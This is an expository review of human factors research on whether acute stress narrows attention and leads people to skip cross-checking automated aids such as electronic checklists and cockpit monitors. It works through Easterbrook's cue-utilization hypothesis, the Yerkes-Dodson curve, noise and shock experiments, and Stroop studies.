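# Attentional narrowing under acute stress and the loss of cross-checking of automated outputs

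## What is a cross-check, and what is acute stress?

Many people work with automated aids, which provide an alert, a diagnosis or a recommendation but leave the decision to the user. Examples are collision warnings in aircraft, drug-interaction alerts in hospital software, and programs that mark suspicious areas on a scan. They are sometimes wrong, so employers usually expect users to compare the output with other evidence before acting on it. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have long suspected that people skip this comparison under acute stress because stress narrows their attention to whatever stands out most.

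### An engine fire in a simulator

*Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) reports one of the earliest relevant experiments, run in the winter of 1990 in a flight simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. It compared two electronic checklists with the ordinary paper one. Twelve two-person crews from a single US airline flew the same route, four with each checklist. Segal (1994), in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*, later analysed the videotapes for another purpose and described the set-up in detail. With the manual electronic checklist, the pilot touched each item on a screen, and the system then sensed whether the crew had done it. The automatic version scanned the aircraft and turned completed items green. It could sense about 70% of the items, and the pilot dealt only with the rest and any that were incomplete.

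On the last leg, just after takeoff from San Francisco, a fire warning lit up for nine seconds, with an alarm. No other instrument showed signs of a fire. Both engines had lost performance, but the right one was much worse. It gave very little thrust, its readings were very low, and the crew could hear a vibration. They had to decide whether to shut an engine down.

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) examined those decisions in *Electronic Checklists*. According to Segal, three of the four crews using the automatic checklist shut down an engine, compared with two of the four using the manual electronic checklist and one of the four using paper. One of the automatic-checklist crews restarted its engine immediately.

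The result is now repeated as a claim about pilots. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, write that an automated checklist wrongly advised shutting down the engine that was not on fire, and that 75% of pilots complied, against 25% with a traditional checklist. The percentages match Segal's counts, but they are percentages of four crews. This account also simplifies what happened, since neither engine was healthy. Segal ties the shutdowns to the brief fire warning and describes the checklist as a device for tracking completed items, which is different from one that told pilots to shut down a good engine. The scoring is also a little unclear, because Segal says in one place that the error was shutting down the left engine, the less damaged one, and in another that Mosier counted any shutdown as poor performance.

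Comparing four crews with four others provides very little evidence. If the checklist made no difference and four of those eight crews would have shut down an engine anyway, chance alone would put three or more of those four in the automatic group 17 times in 70, or about one time in four. Segal points out that Mosier did not test the difference rigorously. An experienced pilot who sat in the cockpit on every flight also rated the automatic-checklist crews highest of the three groups for communication and decision making (4.3 out of 5, against 3.88 for the paper crews).

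The crews' conversations are probably more informative than the shutdowns. Crews that left both engines running discussed more items of information about the aircraft's state, and the number of items fell as the checklist became more automated. Mosier and colleagues concluded that a checklist discourages information gathering when it leads crews to judge a system's state from the checklist instead of from the system itself. They thought the same of asking crews to perform the steps from memory, which involves no automation. Their concern therefore extended somewhat beyond automation to any procedure that becomes automatic, because it gives people less occasion to look for other information.

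These findings do not bear directly on stress. The investigators did not measure it, and they varied the checklist while giving every crew the same emergency. Another experiment would be needed to test whether calmer crews would have looked at more instruments.

### Checks and the errors they prevent

A cross-check is a comparison of an automated output with evidence that does not come from the system that produced it. In the simulator, the fire warning was an output, and a pilot could check it against the engine temperatures. A pilot could cross-check a green item on the automatic checklist by looking at the flaps or the fuel panel itself. Rereading the green item is not a cross-check, and neither is asking a colleague who has seen only the same screen. Evidence can also be only partly independent. If the checklist and the gauge use the same sensor, their agreement is little evidence that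 the sensor works.

People who skip the cross-check can make two kinds of error. A commission error is following an automated recommendation that is wrong. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not report it. For example, a pilot on autopilot may overlook a slow drift in altitude because no alert has sounded, even though the altimeter reading clearly differs from the flight plan.

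*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, measured how often people missed events that an automated monitor failed to announce and how often they followed its wrong recommendations. Eighty students did a simulated flying task in which they tracked a target, followed a map and watched four gauges. Half of them also had a monitor that announced events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the monitor could fail but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The monitor failed to announce six events, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students working without a monitor. On six other occasions, the gauges or the map contradicted the monitor's recommendation. Students followed the recommendation an average of 3.92 times out of six, and nearly a quarter of them followed it every time.

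The students made these errors even though they underestimated the monitor's accuracy, which they put at about 82% when it was about 94%. This is a good reason to distinguish reliance, which is acting on an automated output, from trust, which is an attitude towards the system. Skitka did nothing to alarm the students, so their errors are also a reason to be cautious about explanations that start with stress.

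Automation bias is relying on an automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less than its possible failures warrant. The two overlap, but a complacent operator may never encounter a failure, whereas researchers can identify automation bias only where the person could have obtained contrary evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues make that last condition part of the concept, and they also exclude errors by operators who had an unreasonable workload or no time to verify anything. This exclusion makes sense for their question about moral responsibility, but it is awkward for a question about causes because it would rule out many of the cases in which pressure might be causing the errors.

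Their other distinction is more useful for present purposes. In what they call weak automation bias, a person follows the aid without consulting the evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias the person is aware of that evidence and follows the aid regardless. Both end in the same commission error. A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Let *c* be the chance that a person cross-checks a wrong recommendation, and *d* the chance that someone who has checked it goes along with it anyway. If everyone who does not check simply accepts, then

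share of wrong recommendations accepted = (1 − *c*) + *c* × *d*

With *c* at 80% and *d* at 10%, people accept 28% of the wrong recommendations. If *c* falls to 50%, they accept 55%. They would also accept 55% if *c* stayed at 80% and *d* rose to about 44%. Error counts alone cannot distinguish these two cases, so an experimenter also needs some record of checking, such as whether the person opened or looked at the gauge. The hypothesis about narrowed attention concerns *c*, but stress could instead do its harm through *d*. The remedy would then be quite different, because making the gauge more prominent does little for someone who has already read it.

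### The body under acute stress

Acute stress is a short-lived bodily and mental response to a present threat or demand that a person judges hard to meet. Because it depends on that judgement, an engine failure may cause acute stress in a new pilot but not in an instructor who finds it routine. Arousal is the broader term for the general level of bodily and mental activation. Stress raises arousal, but so do coffee, climbing stairs and good news. An experiment can therefore raise arousal without producing stress.

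The body responds to acute stress on two timescales. The faster response begins within seconds. Sympathetic nerves speed up the heart, widen the pupils, make the palms sweat and prompt the core of the adrenal glands to release adrenaline into the blood. Noradrenaline, a closely related chemical, rises in the brain at about the same time. Once the glands stop releasing adrenaline, its level in the blood halves every few minutes.

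The slower part depends on a series of hormones. The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, signals the pituitary gland, which signals the outer layer of the adrenal glands to release cortisol. Cortisol levels start to rise only after several minutes. In saliva, they typically peak about 20 to 30 minutes after the stressful event began, and they take an hour or more to return to normal.

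So it makes a large difference when experimenters test people. A crew that decides what to do about an engine within two minutes of a fire warning does so during the adrenaline phase, before cortisol has risen much. A volunteer who takes an attention test 25 minutes after a frightening speech has high cortisol and a heart rate that may be back to normal, so the volunteer's results may not apply to the crew.

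### How laboratories produce stress

Researchers cannot ethically expose participants to a real emergency such as an engine fire, so they induce stress by milder means, such as the threat of electric shock. The experimenter attaches electrodes to the participant's wrist and explains that shocks may come at any moment while, for example, the border of the screen is red, but never while it is blue. Few shocks are needed because waiting for them causes most of the stress. The same person can do the same task under threat and in safety a minute apart, and the threat is present during the task, as it would be in a cockpit. To confirm that the threat worked, researchers collect anxiety ratings and measure the sweat response in the skin. Many also measure the startle reflex, because people blink harder at a sudden sound when they are anxious.

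Loud noise in unpredictable bursts is cheaper, but the results are harder to interpret because noise also distracts and masks other sounds. If a participant misses a cue under noise, the cause may be distraction or masking rather than stress.

The Trier Social Stress Test, which psychologists at the University of Trier in Germany introduced in the early 1990s, relies on the fear of being judged. Participants take a few minutes to prepare a talk, as if for a job interview, then speak for five minutes in front of a straight-faced panel and a camera. They then do five minutes of mental arithmetic, such as counting down aloud from a large number in steps of 13 and starting again after every mistake. The procedure reliably raises cortisol, which researchers confirm with saliva samples taken beforehand and at intervals afterwards. It is less suited to studying checking because participants often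 do the task of interest after the panel has left, when their cortisol is still raised but the threat is gone. Another method, holding a hand in ice water, adds pain and takes only a few minutes.

### Threat, time pressure, workload and fatigue

In everyday speech, "stress" also covers several conditions that need separate names. Threat is the prospect of harm to a person's body or standing, as when a pilot smells smoke in the cockpit. Time pressure is having less time than the task needs. A radiologist who has one hour to read thirty scans, and needs five minutes for each, is under time pressure even if he or she feels relaxed. Workload is the total mental effort a person's tasks demand at a given moment, as when a controller has to keep fifteen aircraft in mind. Fatigue is a loss of capacity after long work or short sleep, as with a nurse in the eleventh hour of a night shift.

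All of them could reduce checking, but in different ways. The radiologist may deliberately skip a comparison because there is no time for it. The controller may intend to make the comparison but lose track of it. The nurse's arousal is probably low, so a theory about high arousal would not apply. If people check less under time pressure, that alone is not evidence that stress has narrowed their attention.

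A recent experiment shows how hard it is to separate these conditions, even deliberately. In *Validating Stress Induction for Spaceflight Scenarios*, Nicole, Giguère and colleagues randomly assigned 120 people to one of three stress conditions: time pressure alone, time pressure with a disturbing noise, or time pressure with social evaluation modelled on the Trier test. All participants completed two easy scenarios and a stressful one on a computer task that combines several cockpit-like jobs. The researchers recorded heart rate and breathing rate throughout, and asked participants to rate their stress and workload.

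The stressful scenario raised breathing rate and ratings of stress and workload, but heart rate distinguished it from the two easy scenarios only in the group that faced social evaluation. A researcher who relied on heart rate to confirm stress would therefore have concluded that time pressure, alone or with noise, had failed to cause it, even though the ratings had risen.

That is a decent argument against pooling experiments merely because their participants are all described as stressed. An average over such experiments would mix people whose bodies were responding in different ways. But the comparison also has limits. All three groups were short of time, so it includes no case of threat without time pressure. Rated workload rose together with rated stress, so it cannot separate those two either. Nicole and colleagues were validating measures of stress, and the differences in heart rate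 do not show whether their three conditions would change how people check an automated aid.

The hypothesis is that acute stress reduces the range of cues a person uses, where a cue is any piece of information that could help with the task. J. A. Easterbrook proposed this in 1959 for emotional arousal in general. On this hypothesis, the cues the person stops using include the independent evidence, so the person makes fewer cross-checks and accepts more of the recommendations that are wrong.

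## What did Easterbrook claim, and on what evidence?

By the 1950s psychologists had evidence that emotion disorganises behaviour, but also that it can improve performance. Easterbrook (1959), in *The effect of emotion on cue utilization and the organization of behavior*, tried to explain both with one idea. The paper, published in *Psychological Review*, reviewed earlier experiments and reported no new ones. The subjects of those experiments included hungry rats, paid volunteers and people working in hot rooms. Easterbrook concluded that arousal consistently reduces the range of cues in use. Whether this helps or harms performance would then depend on the task.

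### The range of cue utilization

Easterbrook defined the range of cue utilization as "the total number of environmental cues in any situation that an organism observes", stays oriented towards, responds to, or associates with a response (quoted in *Selective Attention and Incidental Learning*, Fennell's 1970 dissertation on the experiments that followed). Easterbrook inferred that this range had shrunk when people or animals made less use of peripheral cues, which were only occasionally or partly relevant, but kept using the central ones.

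The definition covers more than most experiments measured. A pilot who reads a temperature gauge and then disregards it has still observed it, so the gauge falls within the range. But most experimenters recorded only responses and would have scored the gauge as unused. Their results therefore don't show whether people never noticed a cue or noticed it and did nothing, which is the distinction between weak and strong automation bias.

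Easterbrook claimed that as drive rises, the range of cues used falls, provided that the direction of behaviour stays constant. Drive was the usual word at the time for the overall strength of motivation, whether it came from hunger, fear or the prospect of money. If a frightened driver stops trying to follow a route and starts looking for somewhere to pull over, the direction of behaviour has changed. Different cues become relevant, and the hypothesis no longer clearly predicts what happens to the old ones.

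### Why performance improves and then worsens

The argument also depends on the assumptions that using irrelevant cues alongside relevant ones makes a person's responses somewhat less effective, and that people stop using the irrelevant cues first as the range shrinks.

Suppose a nurse is judging whether a patient is bleeding internally and has ten cues available. Four are relevant, such as the pulse and blood pressure, and six are irrelevant, such as a visitor's conversation and the hum of a pump. A calm nurse takes in all ten. As arousal rises and the range of cues narrows to six, the nurse keeps the four relevant cues and only two of the irrelevant ones, and so is less distracted. If the range narrows to two, the nurse no longer takes in any irrelevant cues but also misses two of the four needed for the judgement.

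The table uses rough numbers to show the turning point. It compares the nurse's task with a harder one in which eight of the ten cues are relevant. The performance score is the percentage of relevant cues in use, minus five points for each irrelevant cue in use.

| Cues in use | Score with four relevant cues | Score with eight relevant cues |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 90 |
| 8 | 80 | 100 |
| 6 | 90 | 75 |
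| 4 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 25 |

Performance peaks when the range equals the number of relevant cues. Shrinking the range from ten to six therefore raises the score on the easier task from 70 to 90 and lowers it on the harder one from 90 to 75. As the range shrinks, performance falls sooner on a task with many relevant cues because there are fewer irrelevant ones to lose first. The five-point penalty is arbitrary, but any positive penalty puts the peak in the same place.

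The hypothesis depends mainly on the order in which people lose cues. If the nurse lost cues at random, a range of six would contain on average 2.4 relevant cues and 3.6 irrelevant ones. The score would drop from 70 to 42, and then to 14 at a range of two, with no improvement at any stage. So the hypothesis requires some process that discards the less relevant cues first. Fennell points out that Easterbrook does not say what that process is. This gap matters because in a diagnosis the person often does not yet know which cues are relevant.

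### Incentives and heat

Bahrick, Fitts and Rankin published the experiment that fits the claim most directly in 1952. Participants continuously tracked a moving target and, by Fennell's account, also responded to lights and dials that needed attention only occasionally. *Interrelationships Between Tracking Performance Measures, Control Dynamics, and the Effects of Incentives* (Tanck and Stokes, 1963) describes the side task as arithmetic instead, but it reports the pattern that Easterbrook relied on, in which tracking improved and side-task performance fell when money was at stake.

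Money raises motivation, but it also gives people a reason to set priorities. A participant who thought tracking mattered most could have neglected the lights on purpose. Bahrick and colleagues expected participants to treat a continuously changing part of the task as more important than an occasional one. The result is therefore good evidence that people redistribute their effort when more is at stake, but much weaker evidence that arousal takes away their ability to use the other cues.

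*The Effects of Thermal Environments and Sleep Deprivation* (Youngling, 1965) describes the design of Bursill's 1958 experiment on heat. Eighteen people already acclimatised to heat worked at 70°F (21°C) and at 105°F (41°C) in very humid air. They followed a moving pointer straight ahead while watching for six lights, placed 20, 50 and 80 degrees to the left and right. In the heat, when the pointer was hard to follow, they missed more of the outer lights than of those nearer the centre. Bursill called this a "funneling of awareness".

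In Bursill's experiment, heat narrowed attention only when the central task was demanding. When the pointer moved more slowly, people detected the lights equally well at every position. Easterbrook's scheme can accommodate this, since a range that has shrunk a little may still cover everything an easy task requires. But because the narrowing depended on both heat and workload, an experimenter who changed both at once could not tell how much each contributed.

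Youngling tested twelve soldiers on close copies of Bursill's apparatus and did not find the funnelling. The conditions differed slightly, because the soldiers had no experimental experience of heat and the air was as hot as Bursill's but drier. In a second experiment with the same men, the six who worked in the heat missed 197 lights and the six at 75°F missed 81, while the two groups' tracking did not differ significantly. Easterbrook would have predicted roughly this pattern, a loss on the side task with no loss on the central one.

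Another of Youngling's results makes that pattern harder to interpret. In the first experiment, the men missed the most lights after a night without sleep, working at the ordinary temperature. People usually think sleep loss lowers arousal. If both heat and sleep loss can make someone miss lights, we can't tell from the number missed whether the person was over-aroused or just tired. The positions of the missed lights might help distinguish the two, but in that experiment neither heat nor sleep loss concentrated the misses at the edges as expected.

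### Drugs, rats and memory

Enoch Callaway and colleagues used drugs to change arousal in studies that continued after 1959. People tended to register peripheral cues less well on amphetamine, a stimulant, and better on atropine. These results are useful support because a drug does not give people a financial reason to rank one task above another. The atropine result is harder to interpret, because the drug slows the brain's electrical rhythms in a way that resembles drowsiness but at ordinary doses also speeds up the heart. Whether it lowers arousal depends on which of these one measures.

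The animal evidence came from experiments on learning. Fennell describes one by Bruner, Matter and Papanek, published in 1955, in which rats learned to choose between black and white. Some had gone without food for longer than others. Towards the end of training, the experimenters added a second cue by making the correct side alternate from one trial to the next. They later removed the difference in brightness, leaving only the alternation to guide the rats. The moderately hungry rats learned to use it faster than the very hungry ones, which suggests they had picked up more of it while they could still rely on brightness.

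Bruner and colleagues thought that strong motivation speeds up learning but narrows it. Fennell suggests that the hungrier rats might instead have started with the same breadth of attention and stopped looking for other cues once they had mastered the first one, which they may have done sooner. Rats that kept practising after they had learned the discrimination also learned less about the alternation, and those rats differed in practice, not hunger. A habit can apparently narrow what an animal learns without any rise in drive. Mosier and colleagues had a similar worry about flight crews who perform a checklist automatically.

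Easterbrook also included experiments on incidental learning, which is what people remember of material they were not told to learn. In one of them, Kohn (1954) had people read a text under relaxed or stressful conditions and compared their memory for essential and less essential details. Its stressful condition is closer to acute stress than hunger or payment is. But memory is an indirect measure of attention, since people may notice something and forget it. In another experiment, by Aborn (1953), the arousing event came after the initial learning. Fennell notes that it could have affected what people retained but not what they initially learned. The experiment therefore cannot be evidence that arousal made people notice less.

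### The Yerkes-Dodson curve

Many textbooks use the name "Yerkes-Dodson law" for an inverted U in which performance rises with arousal up to a point and then falls, with the peak at a lower level of arousal for difficult tasks. Easterbrook's hypothesis would explain the whole curve. As arousal rises, people first stop using irrelevant cues, and performance improves. It peaks when they use only the relevant cues, then falls as they lose those too. Difficult tasks peak earlier if they require more cues, as in the table above.

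The original experiment was narrower than the law. In *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, Yerkes and Dodson (1908) studied how the strength of a stimulus affects the speed of learning in dancing mice, a strain whose inner-ear defect makes them run in circles. A mouse had to enter a white box and avoid a black one, where it received an electric shock. Yerkes and Dodson varied the strength of the shock and made the choice easy, moderate or difficult by changing how much the two boxes differed in brightness. They counted the trials each mouse needed before it chose correctly for three days running.

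The mice learned the moderately difficult discrimination fastest at a middling shock and the difficult one fastest at a fairly weak shock. They learned the easy one faster as the shock became stronger, throughout the range tested. These data suggest that the best level of shock falls as a discrimination gets harder, but only two of the three curves are humped, and Yerkes and Dodson had only a handful of mice at each shock level.

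The experiment also fits Easterbrook's explanation less closely than it appears to. In every version the mouse needed a single cue, the difference in brightness, and Yerkes and Dodson made the choice harder by reducing that difference. Easterbrook's explanation therefore applies only if a fine discrimination uses more cues than a coarse one. Easterbrook did extend the idea to such fine discriminations, but nobody counted the cues the mice were using.

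Yerkes and Dodson also did not measure arousal. The shock punished a wrong choice, so it also signalled a mistake, and a stronger shock may have made that signal clearer as well as frightening the mouse more. Teigen (1994), in *Yerkes-Dodson*, traces how later research and textbooks turned a finding about stimulus strength and habit formation into a much more general law. The 1908 data do not justify extending the finding from mice learning over several days to a person making a decision in two minutes.

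The left, low-arousal side of the curve poses a different problem for the hypothesis. It implies that drowsy people do badly because they use too many cues. That seems unlikely, since drowsy people more often miss things or fail to notice that their performance has slipped. The hypothesis is more plausible as an account of high arousal than of the whole curve.

### Drive, importance and refutation

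Easterbrook treated the different experiments as all raising one quantity, arousal. This made the hypothesis simple, but hunger, heat, money and amphetamine have little in common except that each might raise arousal. Measures of arousal also do not always rise together. When people look at interesting pictures, for example, their pupils widen while their hearts slow down. Most of the evidence came from people or animals that faced no immediate threat, so it could support a claim about arousal without showing whether acute stress has the same effect.

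Easterbrook also moved between two ideas of what shrinks. Fennell distinguishes the total amount of information a person takes in from the degree to which attention concentrates on part of the situation. In the experiment with payments, tracking improved as the side task declined, so participants may have taken in as much information as before and distributed their attention differently. That result is evidence of concentration, but the cue-count example requires a fall in the total. According to Fennell, the experiments Easterbrook used to define the range offer hardly any evidence of such a fall.

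The greatest risk of circularity comes from how "central" is defined. Bahrick and colleagues counted as peripheral anything that the participant regarded as relatively unimportant, even if it belonged to the main task. This is sensible, because importance need not depend on position. *Cognitive tunneling* (1983) reports a test in which the main task itself was at the edge of vision, with results that partly supported Easterbrook. But the definition allows an experimenter to decide afterwards what was central. The experimenter could say that the side lights must have mattered to participants who kept responding to them under stress and were peripheral for those who stopped, so no result would count against the hypothesis.

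A fair test must fix the cues' order of importance beforehand, for instance through instructions and payments, and confirm it by observing what people attend to when calm. It must also show that arousal rose, preferably by more than one method, and that people were still pursuing the same goal. The hypothesis would fail if people used low-priority cues as much as before, lost high-priority cues first, or lost relevant cues while still using irrelevant ones. An equal decline across all cues would suggest general impairment instead of narrowing.

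The word "consistently" makes the claim easier to refute because it rules out frequent exceptions. Fennell counted 52 comparisons between more and less aroused groups, published from 1959 onwards. The predicted reduction appeared in 19 but not in 30, and Fennell could not classify the other three. Some of the 30 may have failed to show it because the groups were small or the experimenter misjudged which cues were peripheral. Still, they make it hard to maintain that arousal narrows the range of cues regardless of the task or the source of the arousal.

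## Does stress narrow attention, and which cues survive?

Fennell's count pooled arousal from many sources, so it could hide a narrowing that occurs mainly when people feel threatened. Weltman, Smith and Egstrom tested something close to this in 1971. They shut people in a pressure chamber and told them it would simulate a dive to 60 feet, but never raised the pressure. The participants did a central visual task while watching for a light at the edge of their vision. They had faster heart rates, reported more anxiety and missed more lights than people who did the same tasks without the supposed dive. The two groups did about equally well on the central task.

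This is fairly good evidence that believing in a danger can make people miss things. But the light was both far from the centre and less important than the main task, so the result does not show why they missed it. Stress might shrink the area in which people notice anything. It might make them notice only the most salient cues, such as the brightest or loudest. Or it might make them miss whatever matters least to the task, wherever it is.

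How to protect a cross-check depends on whether location, salience or priority determines which cues people still notice under stress. If location does, an aircraft maker could move a gauge closer to the centre of the panel, and if salience does, it could make the gauge brighter. If priority does, neither change will help much unless pilots also think the gauge matters. Definitions often blur these possibilities. *Easterbrook's cue-utilization hypothesis*, Arnould's entry in an online vocabulary of research terms, says that attention goes to "the most salient, central cues". A fire alarm is usually both salient and central, but a fuel reading can be central to a decision and still easy to overlook.

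### Shocks, sounds and a useful light

In Bacon's 1974 experiment, participants followed a moving target while listening for faint sounds. *Effects of noise on visual orienting* (Spencer, 1987) reports that electric shocks made them worse at detecting the sounds. A shrinking field of view cannot explain this, because the secondary cue was a sound. Bacon also asked whether shocked participants heard less or had just become more reluctant to report a sound, and concluded that their sensitivity had fallen. This supports the idea that people under stress fail to take a cue in.

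Cornsweet showed in 1969 that people can use a distant cue more when they are aroused. *The Effect of Arousal on a Selective Attention Task* (Pearson, 1982) describes the set-up. Participants looked at a point with a light five degrees to each side. After a warning click, one of the two lights came on, and participants pressed the matching button. On half the trials, another light on the same side, 90 degrees out and level with the participant's head, came on half a second earlier and showed which button to press.

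Participants facing shocks responded significantly faster when they had this early warning, but less aroused participants did not. This is weaker evidence than a significant difference between the groups would be, but the pattern is the opposite of what a shrinking visual field would produce. Cornsweet's explanation was that the outer light was relevant to the task, and that people who wanted to avoid a shock had a strong reason to use it.

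### Noise and the odds of a signal

G. R. J. Hockey made the most systematic attempt to separate location from priority, in experiments published in 1970. He used Bursill's arrangement of a tracking task and six lights, but with loud noise instead of heat. In the first experiment, noise helped people with the tracking task and with detecting the central lights, but they missed more of the outer ones. This looked like Bursill's funnel, but Hockey saw another possible explanation. Because the flashes were brief, people were more likely to catch those close to the tracking task. They might have come to believe that more flashes occurred there, and so looked there more often.

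In the next experiment each light stayed on until the participant responded, so participants saw every signal and could learn how often each light really came on. In one condition all the lights were equally likely, and in the other the central lights were favoured four to one. If noise shrinks the visual field, it should help people respond to central lights in both conditions. If it strengthens the priorities people already have, it should help them respond to central lights only when those lights are more likely.

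The results favoured priority as the explanation. With the odds at four to one, noise sped up responses to the lights 20 degrees out and slowed responses to those at 50 and 80 degrees. With equal odds, noise did not speed up responses to the central lights. It still improved tracking and worsened responses to the lights, which makes sense because the instructions had put tracking first.

| Difference between the cues | Arousal's effect if location decides | Arousal's effect if priority decides | Result |
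|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only (all lights equally likely) | Central lights gain | Central lights gain nothing | No gain |
| Distance and likelihood (central lights favoured four to one) | Central lights gain, outer lights lose | Central lights gain, outer lights lose | Central lights gained, outer lights lost |
| Distance and usefulness (the outermost light gives early warning) | People use the outermost light less | People use the outermost light more | More use |

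Hockey found a different pattern in people who had gone a night without sleep. They got worse at tracking and at detecting the central lights, which were likely to come on, but not at detecting the outer lights, which were unlikely to. Sleep loss seemed to even out the priorities that noise had sharpened. If so, a tired nurse and a frightened one could both miss a reading, but the tired nurse might miss the most important reading.

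Hockey, in *Individual differences in performance changes due to loud noise*, describes noise as amplifying all the priorities a person brings to a task. This would explain why noise sometimes improves performance on simple tasks, where people otherwise get bored and lose focus, and harms complex ones that need a balanced spread of attention. In Hockey's experiments, the effect appeared mainly in extroverts, while introverts were already more selective in quiet. However, the samples were small for comparing personalities.

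A cue can also deserve priority because it is important. Fire warnings are rare but important, and so are instrument readings that contradict a usually reliable aid. If stress removes unlikely cues, it should threaten cross-checks in particular. But if it removes cues that people consider unimportant, a pilot who takes the instrument seriously may keep looking at it. Hockey's results can't show which kind of cue stress removes, because the four-to-one odds varied only likelihood. Smith's 1982 memory experiment varied importance through its instructions. Spencer reports that noise improved recall of either words or their locations, depending on which the instructions prioritized.

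Another of Hockey's experiments, from 1973, comes closer to measuring checking behaviour. Participants watched for faults on three displays and had to press a button for a brief look at any of them. Noise strengthened their preference for the displays most likely to show a fault. As the session went on, people working in quiet increasingly took a second look before reporting a fault, and people working in noise did so less. This is a direct record of people confirming less, which most experiments on narrowing do not provide, but a second look at the same display is not a cross-check, and noise is not the same as threat.

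### A disputed replication

In 1978 Forster and Grierson reported that they could not reproduce Hockey's effect. They first made the outer lights more likely to come on. Participants responded faster to lights they expected, but noise did not increase this advantage. Forster and Grierson then repeated the original experiment in Hockey's laboratory with the original equipment, and found no significant difference between noise and quiet.

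Hockey replied that a mechanical alteration to the equipment after the first experiments had made the tracking task harder. Forster and Grierson's participants stayed on target only 30–40% of the time, compared with 60–70% for Hockey's. They might have become discouraged and stopped treating tracking as the main task, leaving no clear priority for noise to strengthen. The noise levels were also closer together, at 80 and 92 decibels instead of 70 and 100. Pearson doubts that this mattered, because other researchers had produced arousal with quieter noise.

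In 1981 Hartley raised a more basic problem, that the attempted replication had too few participants. Forster and Grierson tested eight people, and Hartley calculated that they needed 32 for an 85% chance of detecting Hockey's effect. Under the usual assumptions for comparing the same people in two conditions, a study of eight would detect an effect of that size only about one time in four, so Forster and Grierson would probably have found nothing even if Hockey was right.

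In Hartley's own attempt, people in 95-decibel noise responded faster to the central lights, which were more likely to come on, and more slowly to the outer ones, as Hockey had found, but their tracking got worse. Loeb, Jones and Cohen found no effect on monitoring, even with continuous noise of 105–110 decibels and bangs of 136 decibels.

Pearson then designed a simpler test. Participants pressed a key whenever a dot appeared on a screen, either in the centre or at one of four surrounding positions. In some blocks 120 of the 144 dots appeared in the centre, and in others 120 appeared around it. Participants responded faster to dots in the centre and to dots where they expected them, and 100-decibel noise changed neither advantage. A second, hour-long experiment gave the same result. Pearson analysed only 17 people in the first experiment and 16 in the second, so the experiments could have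 missed a modest effect. The outermost dots were also only 13 degrees from the centre, and participants had no second task competing for their attention.

The null results led Hockey to broaden the hypothesis. Hockey now counted selectivity as increased if performance on the main task improved while the secondary task stayed the same or got worse, or if the main task stayed the same while the secondary task got worse. This is reasonable, because people may work harder to protect the main task, but it makes the hypothesis easier to support. Hartley's participants, whose tracking got worse, still do not fit any of these patterns.

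Location is also harder to rule out as an explanation than the table suggests. The cleanest test would be to give the outer cues priority and check whether noise helps people use them. Pearson wrote in 1982 that nobody had found greater selectivity in noise for cues expected in the periphery. Spencer, however, cites work from 1969 in which Hockey gave outer signals high priority and noise improved their detection. Cornsweet's experiment also supports this result, although it used shocks and its outer light was a hint, not a target. Priority therefore explains the evidence better than location does, but the crucial experiment has replicated poorly.

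Spencer ran eleven further experiments with 90-decibel noise and found that the effect depended on how people knew where to look. Noise made no difference when a cue just before each target indicated its likely position. When participants learned the likely position only at the start of a block, their attention tended to drift, and noise helped them keep it in place. Spencer concluded that noise changes the strategy people use, a less mechanical process than "narrowing" suggests.

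### Colours and words

The Stroop task puts the relevant and irrelevant cues in the same place. People identify the colour in which a word appears, and they are slower when the word names another colour, as when "red" appears in blue, a delay known as interference. *Selective attention improves under stress* (Chajut and Algom, 2003) compared theories that make opposite predictions about this delay. Interference should fall if stress reduces the use of irrelevant information, but rise if stress uses up the attention people need to ignore the word or makes unwanted thoughts more intrusive. In a series of experiments, selectivity improved under stress.

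Distance cannot explain this, and salience does not easily explain it. Practised readers read words almost automatically, so the word is hard to ignore even though it has low priority. If stress made people attend more to whatever is hardest to ignore, interference should have increased.

Booth (2018), in *Reduced Stroop Interference Under Stress*, pointed out that the earlier experiments, including Chajut and Algom's, contained some trials in which the word and the colour matched, so reading the word occasionally helped. Stress might have changed how people responded to those trials without changing attention itself. Booth removed the matching trials and tested 59 students in Istanbul, who heard three one-second tones at unpredictable moments. The tones were startlingly loud for one group (96 decibels) and comfortable for the other (60 decibels). Three seconds of sound could not have masked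 much, so this design avoids one of the usual objections to using noise as a stressor.

The loud group reported more stress and showed less interference. The groups did not differ on neutral trials, in which strings of symbols replaced the words. Booth's statistics imply a large but imprecisely estimated difference in interference, about 0.9 standard deviations with a 95% interval of roughly 0.35 to 1.4.

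Booth also tested whether stress had helped people suppress the word deliberately. Someone who has just suppressed the word "red" is usually slower to identify red on the next trial, so stronger suppression should lengthen this delay. Stress did not change the delay significantly, but the data were only 2.8 times as likely if stress had no effect on it as if it had one. This is only weak evidence for a loss of cues over improved control.

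### When arousal broadens attention

In the work discussed so far, people's aims determine which cues they keep. Orehek (2009) argues in *The Role of Epistemic Motivation in the Link Between Arousal and Focus* that aims can also determine whether arousal narrows attention at all. Most tests of Easterbrook's hypothesis made one task explicitly more important than the other, so participants already had a reason to focus, which arousal may simply have strengthened. On Orehek's account, arousal should broaden the attention of someone who is trying to consider more information.

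The first of Orehek's eight studies tested this with 53 undergraduates. They rated their current arousal and completed a scale measuring need for closure, the desire for a firm answer instead of continued uncertainty. They then judged which patterns were more alike, deciding, for example, whether a large square made of small triangles was more like a square made of squares or a triangle made of triangles. Choosing the pattern with the same large shape counted as broad attention.

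Across the whole sample, arousal was almost unrelated to breadth of attention. Greater arousal went with narrower attention among students who wanted closure (a standardised slope of −0.41) and with broader attention among those with little need for it (0.33, at the edge of statistical significance). Three more studies manipulated both arousal and need for closure, and another four contrasted a drive to keep moving with a tendency to compare alternatives. Arousal narrowed attention when people wanted closure or movement, and broadened it when they wanted to avoid closure or to compare alternatives.

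This could matter for checking, because a pilot who wants to rule out a false alarm has a different aim from one who wants the uncertainty to end. Orehek also cites evidence that time pressure, fatigue and noise increase the need for closure. Some apparent effects of arousal might therefore come from a wish to settle a question quickly. But Orehek manipulated arousal with passages and pictures, which are mild compared with danger, and judging the overall shape of a pattern differs from looking for contrary evidence.

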